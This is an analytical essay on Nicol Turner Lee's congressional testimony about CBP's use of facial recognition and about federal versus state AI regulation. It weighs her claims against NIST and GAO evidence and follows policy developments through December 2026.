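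In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests facial recognition algorithms, tested more than 100 of them for differences between groups. With many algorithms, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. They were also two to five times as common for women as for men. But in the most accurate algorithms the differences in false positives were "undetectable," and an earlier version of the algorithm used by U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was among the best on many measures.

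Turner Lee reported NIST's finding that false negative rates were highest for Asian and American Indian faces and lowest for Black faces. This does little to support her argument that Black travelers would face more delays. NIST got that result from police mugshots. It found that false negatives in lower-quality photographs taken at border crossings were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, which would have supported her argument much better.

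Barragán asked what happened outside the laboratory, even if race and gender bias was undetectable in the best algorithms. Turner Lee answered that poor lighting on darker skin, glasses or a new hairstyle could still cause errors. A laboratory test of an algorithm does not measure the effects of the camera at the gate, the light in the terminal or the agent running the line.

In a field test in May and June 2019, CBP testers found that the departure system correctly matched 98 percent of the photographs it received and made false matches less than 0.1 percent of the time. The larger problem was that the cameras captured only about 80 percent of the travelers they should have, against a target of 97 percent, because equipment failed or airline staff waved through families and people in wheelchairs to speed up boarding. The system therefore matched about 78 of every 100 travelers.

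This test supports CBP on overall accuracy but leaves Turner Lee's question about race open. CBP told GAO that its own data showed demographics had a negligible effect on matching. But CBP had data only on travelers' age, gender and nationality, not their race or ethnicity, so it could not check directly whether the system failed Black travelers more often. This gap supports Turner Lee's argument better than the *Gender Shades* figures do. She instead criticized CBP for reviewing only two flights per airport per week, which GAO had reported in 2020. Gambler told the same hearing that CBP had since added enough other monitoring to satisfy GAO's recommendation.

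NIST's July 2021 results were even better. In simulated flight boardings, at least 18 algorithms could identify 99.5 percent of passengers from one look at the camera when the database held several photographs of each person. Six could do so with a single stored photograph. Turner Lee cited these results but stressed that they assumed good conditions.

Turner Lee reported that CBP had used facial recognition on 51.1 million arriving air travelers between May 2019 and September 2021. At that scale, even a 0.5 percent failure rate would have left about 255,000 people unrecognized.

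This figure only illustrates the scale, because the 0.5 percent comes from the best algorithms in a simulation of departures, while the 51.1 million are real arrivals and may count frequent travelers more than once. At the 2 percent failure rate of CBP's field test, the number would be about one million. An officer would have looked at most of these people's passports. We can't tell from either number how many people were delayed for long or whether they came disproportionately from one group.

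### The members' questions

Higgins said in his opening statement that Republicans and Democrats were "not that far apart." He wanted to use facial recognition "with proper restraints and controls." He thought it could help Mexicans who crossed on foot to shop for their neighbors and waited up to four hours in line. By the end of his first round of questions, he saw the subcommittee "moving toward some common ground."

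Nobody defended the missing signs or the failure to audit airlines, and Barragán said the face scan had sped up her own travel. Mayra Flores, a Texas Republican, hoped the technology would help against cartels and child traffickers but also wanted privacy safeguards. She asked how many human trafficking cases it had stopped, and Gambler did not know whether anyone had the data.

Higgins and Scott disagreed about what travelers had consented to. Higgins, a former police officer, argued that travelers had willingly given the government their photographs and that the police could already look up a driver's license picture. Scott answered that he had handed over his photograph to get a passport, not to let the government identify him whenever it liked. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, asked whether another biometric would protect privacy better. Scott suggested fingerprints, and said CBP had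 chosen faces largely because they were easy to collect, which also made the system easy to expand.

Higgins and Scott also disagreed about a 2019 data breach. An employee of a CBP subcontractor had copied about 184,000 images of travelers from a pilot project in Texas, and hackers then broke into the company's network. Higgins and Tanciar treated the copying as a crime by an employee who broke the rules. Scott thought it showed that CBP could not protect the data. The department's inspector general had found that CBP did not use all the security controls available to it, which partly supported Scott's view.

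Turner Lee received fewer questions about CBP itself. When asked how to hold private suppliers accountable, she recommended third-party civil rights audits and more diverse teams. She also wanted airport signs to be in several languages and accessible to people with disabilities. She again misstated the results of the test that compared members of Congress with mugshots, this time saying that it had misidentified a majority of the Congressional Black Caucus. The test falsely matched only about 11 people of color, and the caucus had around 50 members.

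### What changed afterwards

Turner Lee returned to the subject on March 8, 2024, in a statement to the US Commission on Civil Rights, an independent federal agency that investigates discrimination and reports to Congress and the president. The commission was examining how the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development used facial recognition. In its report that September, the commission recommended that Congress direct NIST to develop a way for agencies to test their systems in real-world settings. Such tests would address the weakness in the evidence that she and Barragán had discussed in 2022.

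CBP made some of the improvements GAO had asked for. It published a list of the places where it uses facial recognition, explained online how to opt out and rewrote its signs. But it had missed its target for capturing photographs, and officials told GAO in 2022 that they were dropping the target because airlines took part voluntarily and CBP could not staff every gate.

The largest change came on October 27, 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security issued *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure*, a final rule that took effect on December 26. CBP may now photograph every noncitizen who enters or leaves the country, including permanent residents. The old rules had exempted children under 14, people over 79, most diplomats and many Canadian visitors, and had limited departure checks to pilot programs at no more than 15 airports and seaports. Bloomberg Government's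 *US to Photograph All Non-Americans Entering, Exiting Country* described the rule as part of the Trump administration's wider efforts to collect data on immigrants. The first Trump administration had proposed the rule in November 2020. Most of the 320 public comments opposed it, and the department adopted it without substantive changes.

Citizens can still opt out, and the 12-hour limit on keeping their photographs remains. But the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged that some locations may have lacked adequate signs, and that some citizens who declined a photograph said officials had sent them to secondary inspection or told them they could not board. It also admitted that CBP had improperly delayed some travelers after a mismatch. These admissions support Turner Lee's first and third recommendations. The department made less progress on the second. When commenters asked what data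 the developers had used to train the software, it replied that the information was proprietary, although Turner Lee had warned in 2022 against leaving the technology a "black box" in private hands.

The department estimated the net cost at $722 million for 2017 through 2029, using a 3 percent discount rate, and could not put a value on security, the main benefit. Civil liberties groups objected to the expansion of government power, according to Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry-exit, CBP to photograph all noncitizens at US borders*.

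Scott's fear that the system would spread also proved well founded. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement officers were identifying people away from the border with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that drew on the Traveler Verification Service. Scott had asked for the system to be confined to entry and exit, and for law enforcement to be barred from searching it for leads. Those limits would have prohibited this use of the system, but Turner Lee's recommendations would not clearly have done so.

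Congress did not enact those limits. The moratorium bill Scott supported expired with that Congress in January 2023. A later bipartisan proposal, the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, would restrict face scans at airport security checkpoints, which a different agency runs. It had not become law when DHS issued its rule.

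## Federal and state regulation of AI, 2024 and 2025

Turner Lee testified on AI policy twice before the same House Oversight subcommittee, both times as the Democrats' witness and with Nancy Mace as chair. At the first hearing, on March 21, 2024, members argued about whether President Biden had regulated AI without authority from Congress. President Trump had revoked Biden's order by the second hearing, on September 17, 2025, and the main dispute there was whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI.

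### The Biden order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It gave more than 50 federal agencies over 100 tasks, many of them about the government's own use of AI. The controversial part was section 4.2, which required companies training or planning to train very powerful models to notify the Commerce Department and share their safety test results. The main threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, which apparently no model had yet reached. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry to supply what national defense requires.

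Mace called this use of the law illegal, and 20 state attorneys general had written to the Commerce Department to object. The other three witnesses agreed with her, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who made the fullest legal argument, said that the country had no shortage of AI and that reports to the government would not produce more of it. He added that a president could not use an old statute to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute feared that developers would come to need the government's permission to innovate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also wanted Congress to override state and local AI laws.

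Turner Lee told the subcommittee that President Biden's executive order on AI was "preparation," not overreach. In *How the White House Executive Order on AI ensures an effective governance regime* (2024), she traced the order to the White House "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights," a NIST framework for managing AI risks, and safety commitments by seven companies. Brookings discloses beneath her statement that three of those companies, Google, Meta and Microsoft, are donors. She argued that common rules would give companies certainty, which would help them innovate. She said Biden had used the Defense Production Act because Congress had not acted.

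This explains why Biden wanted the order but does not answer Chilson's argument. The earlier measures Turner Lee listed were voluntary or nonbinding, so they are poor precedents for a duty that might carry criminal penalties. When William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked who could go to jail for failing to report, she agreed that enforcement needed clarifying. She was the only witness who trusted the Commerce Department to keep the companies' secrets from foreign adversaries. Mace had just pointed out that hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email, and Turner Lee gave no reason for her confidence.

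Turner Lee could have defended the order on stronger legal grounds. The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information from companies, and the Commerce Department has used that power for decades to survey defense suppliers. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether anyone had used the law to extract information, Thierer said he knew of no case, and nobody corrected him. It is less clear whether the power covers continuing reports on safety tests, and no court decided the question before Trump revoked the order.

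Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat, defended the order, arguing that Congress was failing to legislate. He said it had passed 31 laws, half of them to name post offices. Timmons replied that a slow Congress does not give the president the right to legislate. Turner Lee, who had warned in 2023 that the next president could reverse the order, also wanted legislation. A month before the hearing, Turner Lee and Malamud (2024) urged Congress to act on the bipartisan AI bills members had already proposed, in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy*.

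Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked how AI threatened marginalized people in particular. Turner Lee said that people often do not know what factors go into automated decisions about credit, housing or criminal justice, and so cannot tell why they have lost an opportunity. Pressley then asked whether the order did enough about bias. "I wholeheartedly agree," Turner Lee replied, and praised it for using the words "equity" and "parity." Those words show what the administration intended, but she offered no evidence that the order would reduce bias. She was more useful when Pressley finally asked what Congress should add. She recommended limits on facial recognition short of a ban, a data privacy law and protection for elections. Pressley's office published the whole exchange in a press release, *Pressley Calls for Congress to Address Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

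### Her requests in September 2025

Trump published his AI Action Plan in July 2025. It aimed to keep the United States ahead of other countries by speeding up AI adoption, data center construction and chip manufacturing. Turner Lee approved of its plans for training but thought competition with China would push consumer protection aside.

Turner Lee told the subcommittee that developers and governments should take responsibility for how AI systems are designed and used, that the country needed more talent, and that Congress should deal with present harms while watching for unknown ones. Most of her specific requests came under the first point. She wanted people to oversee automated decisions, companies to disclose them and independent auditors to check them. She also wanted Congress to fund the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) properly and leave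 the states free to legislate.

Her best argument for human oversight came from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored reports of child neglect. By her account, the software flagged a disproportionate number of Black families for mandatory investigation, and social workers disagreed with its risk scores a third of the time. Without the social workers, nobody would have questioned the scores, though their disagreement does not prove that they were right.

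The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows why Turner Lee wanted well-funded regulators. In 2023 it told lenders that they must give applicants accurate reasons for denying them credit, however complex the software. This requirement does little for applicants if the bureau cannot afford to enforce it, and Congress cut the bureau's funding in the summer of 2025.

Her request for audits was less developed. She did not say which systems auditors should examine, what standard they should apply or who should pay them. Audits of a chatbot and a lending model would have little in common, so a legislator could not have drafted a bill from her statement.

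### Whether Congress should stop the states

Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, asked for a ten-year pause on enforcing state and local AI laws while Congress wrote a national law. She said state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of which conflicted with one another. More than 80 percent of her association's 1,200 members are startups or small and mid-sized businesses, which cannot easily pay lawyers to track all the bills. Mace was sympathetic because AI companies sell across state lines.

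The House had passed such a moratorium in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Turner Lee took the vote as a sign of broad support for state regulation. The Center for American Progress (2025) attributes the result to how the sponsors wrote the measure to fit the Senate's budget rules, and notes that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promised to bring it back.

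Turner Lee answered Fabrizio that the states had stepped in because Congress had not. She wrote that 38 states had enacted over 100 AI measures since January. By these figures, only about one bill in ten had become law, so a small firm has far fewer laws to obey than Fabrizio's count of a thousand bills suggests, though these figures don't measure whether the laws protect anyone.

Two settlements are better evidence. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general obtained $2.5 million from a student loan company for allegedly failing to guard against the harm its automated lending models could do to Black, Hispanic and noncitizen students. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, a Republican, settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals, over the company's claims about the software's accuracy. Turner Lee mistakenly wrote that he had held hospitals accountable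 for AI that made deceptive claims and affected patients' health. She described both cases only in her written statement, but Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* (2025) quoted her descriptions as if she had spoken them.

The cases show that state officials can act against harmful or misleading uses of AI. But both attorneys general used existing laws that apply to businesses generally, and the House moratorium made an exception for such laws, so it would probably have allowed both settlements. Turner Lee needed examples of people whom a new state AI law had protected, and she gave none.

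Turner Lee objected more strongly to the AI Action Plan, which suggested withholding federal AI funds from states with "burdensome" AI regulations but did not define the word. She pointed out that a legislature may pass no AI laws if it cannot tell which ones will cost the state money.

In 2024, Turner Lee urged Congress to act so that the country would not have "a patchwork of state laws." At that hearing Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, cited the Tenth Amendment and suggested letting the states experiment. In 2025 she defended the states' experiments, while Burlison worried that a single state could "squelch" the industry. Control of the White House had changed in between, which may explain some of the difference. But Turner Lee wanted federal consumer protection in both years, and the moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them with a federal one.

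Turner Lee and Burlison did agree on privacy. He complained about daily calls from strangers who knew which rental homes he owned, and suggested extending HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, to other personal data. When he asked her to comment, she said a national privacy standard was "way overdue" and should govern what goes into AI systems and what comes out. Earlier she had told Mace that a national AI policy limiting the states would be "too premature."

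The two positions are compatible if the privacy law sets a minimum that states can exceed. HIPAA mostly works this way, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. The positions conflict if the privacy law replaces state laws, which lawyers call preemption. A preemptive law covering all of an AI system's inputs and outputs would displace many of the state laws she was defending.

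Turner Lee did not say whether she wanted a federal privacy law to set a minimum standard or to replace differing state rules. Fabrizio also asked for a federal privacy law, but she wanted it to spare companies from following different rules in each state, so a minimum would not have satisfied her. Disagreement over this choice has helped stop earlier privacy bills that had support from both parties. When Burlison asked Fabrizio which specific rules she would put in a federal framework, she offered to get back to him.

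### Talent and jobs

On talent, Turner Lee argued that the administration was undermining its own plan by revoking visas and cutting research grants. She wrote that first- or second-generation immigrants had founded or co-founded 77 percent of the top US AI companies. When she spoke, she said only "first-generation immigrants," although some of the founders were the American-born children of immigrants. The figure seems to come from a 2023 study by the National Foundation for American Policy, which put immigrants alone at 65 percent. Her most relevant figure for visa policy was that 42 percent of the companies had a founder who first came to the US as an international student.

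John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, asked whether hiring should be colorblind. Turner Lee said the country needed the best people, with the doors open to all communities. Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, accepted colorblind hiring but warned that foreign nationals, including Chinese nationals, were developing some of the most sensitive technology. Turner Lee had written that Chinese-born scientists faced scrutiny "under the guise of national security," but she did not say how companies should protect such work.

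Shontel Brown of Ohio, the senior Democrat, cited McKinsey research showing that Black workers are concentrated in jobs at high risk of automation. She asked about the AI Equity Lab and what the government could do for workers. Turner Lee recommended AI literacy, mentoring and new skills. She expected AI to change jobs more than eliminate them, though she thought front-line workers with union jobs were at risk. Burlison compared AI to the tractor, which made each farmer more productive. Turner Lee agreed and added that farmers had told her a tractor is only as good as its broadband.

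Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was not satisfied with more training as a remedy. At a job fair in his district, he had met graduates who had good technical skills but could not find work. Hammond said the government already ran 46 employment and training programs, and that such programs tend not to work well. Turner Lee's proposals do little for the graduates Subramanyam met. Her more practical suggestions were that companies should say which jobs they expect to lose, and that officials should distinguish a data center's permanent jobs from temporary construction jobs.

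### Forecasts of AGI

Hammond and Turner Lee disagreed most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Hammond relied on measurements by the research organization METR, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. That length had been doubling every four to seven months. GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, could complete tasks that take people two hours and 17 minutes. Two more doublings would raise this to about nine hours, a full workday, between May and November 2026.

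Mace asked Hammond about Elon Musk's prediction that the "singularity," when AI builds its own successors, could come as early as 2026. Hammond called that date "pretty aggressive" and leaned toward 2029 for human-level AI. McGuire then told Turner Lee that Hammond had said 2026 and asked for her estimate. She expected it to take longer and called the idea "a little bit more hypothetical."

In her written statement, she attributed such doubts to "many external researchers," but at the hearing she said she shared them. She pointed out that companies define AGI differently and have no agreed test for it. She also cited a survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters doubted that current methods would lead to AGI.

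Hammond's forecasts have held up much better. By December 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also thought superintelligent AI mathematicians were plausible by the end of 2025. That was too early, but AI has since solved some famous open problems in mathematics.

Hammond had also expected AI's abilities to stay uneven for several more years, with AI proving new theorems but still failing at things people find easy. Turner Lee and Hammond were both right to doubt that AGI would arrive by 2026, but Turner Lee underestimated how fast AI would improve.

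Turner Lee's argument for dealing with present harms does not depend on when AGI arrives, since a biased lending model does damage either way. But because of her doubts about AGI, she proposed little for more capable systems beyond continued audits. Hammond, whom the Republicans had invited, wanted the government to monitor the most advanced models in real time, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Section 4.2, which Turner Lee had defended and Mace had called illegal, had a similar purpose.

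### The fight over state laws since the hearing

In November 2025, Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI, according to WLF (2026), the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation. Supporters of a moratorium tried to add one to the annual defense bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it failed.

On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to deny some BEAD broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered onerous. It also directed two of his advisers to work with Congress on a law preempting state AI laws. According to DC Journal, that law would make exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI.

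An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to win its cases. Turner Lee's defense of Biden, that a president may act because Congress has not, would also allow Trump to act. She could reply that Biden was adding protections, while Trump was attacking ones that states had already adopted. Route Fifty's *How preemption worsens the AI accountability gap* (2026) similarly argued that preemption without strong national rules would concentrate power in a few federal offices and dominant companies.

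The White House published its proposals for a law in March 2026. *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), from Hammond's institute, the Foundation for American Innovation, welcomed them and described a new consensus that Congress should not preempt state laws without a national framework to replace them. This was a concession to critics such as Turner Lee, because the 2025 moratorium had contained no such framework. But the proposal would use the phrase "undue burden," which Just Security points out has no established meaning in federal preemption law, so states would face much the same uncertainty as they did over "burdensome" in the AI Action Plan.

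In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined a national framework with preemption of state law. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) warned in August that the dispute over preemption could keep other bills from passing. One was the AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment.

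Meanwhile, the Trump administration took more control of advanced models itself. A June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Chilson had warned in 2024 that presidents would keep stretching the Defense Production Act if Biden's order stood. Trump revoked that order, then used a different law to impose a much harsher control than the order's reporting requirement.

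By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of them yet law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions.

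None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which fits what Turner Lee asked for in 2025. They go further than she did on advanced models. But they probably wouldn't cover a bank's lending model or a county's child welfare software, so they would do little for the people she was most concerned about.
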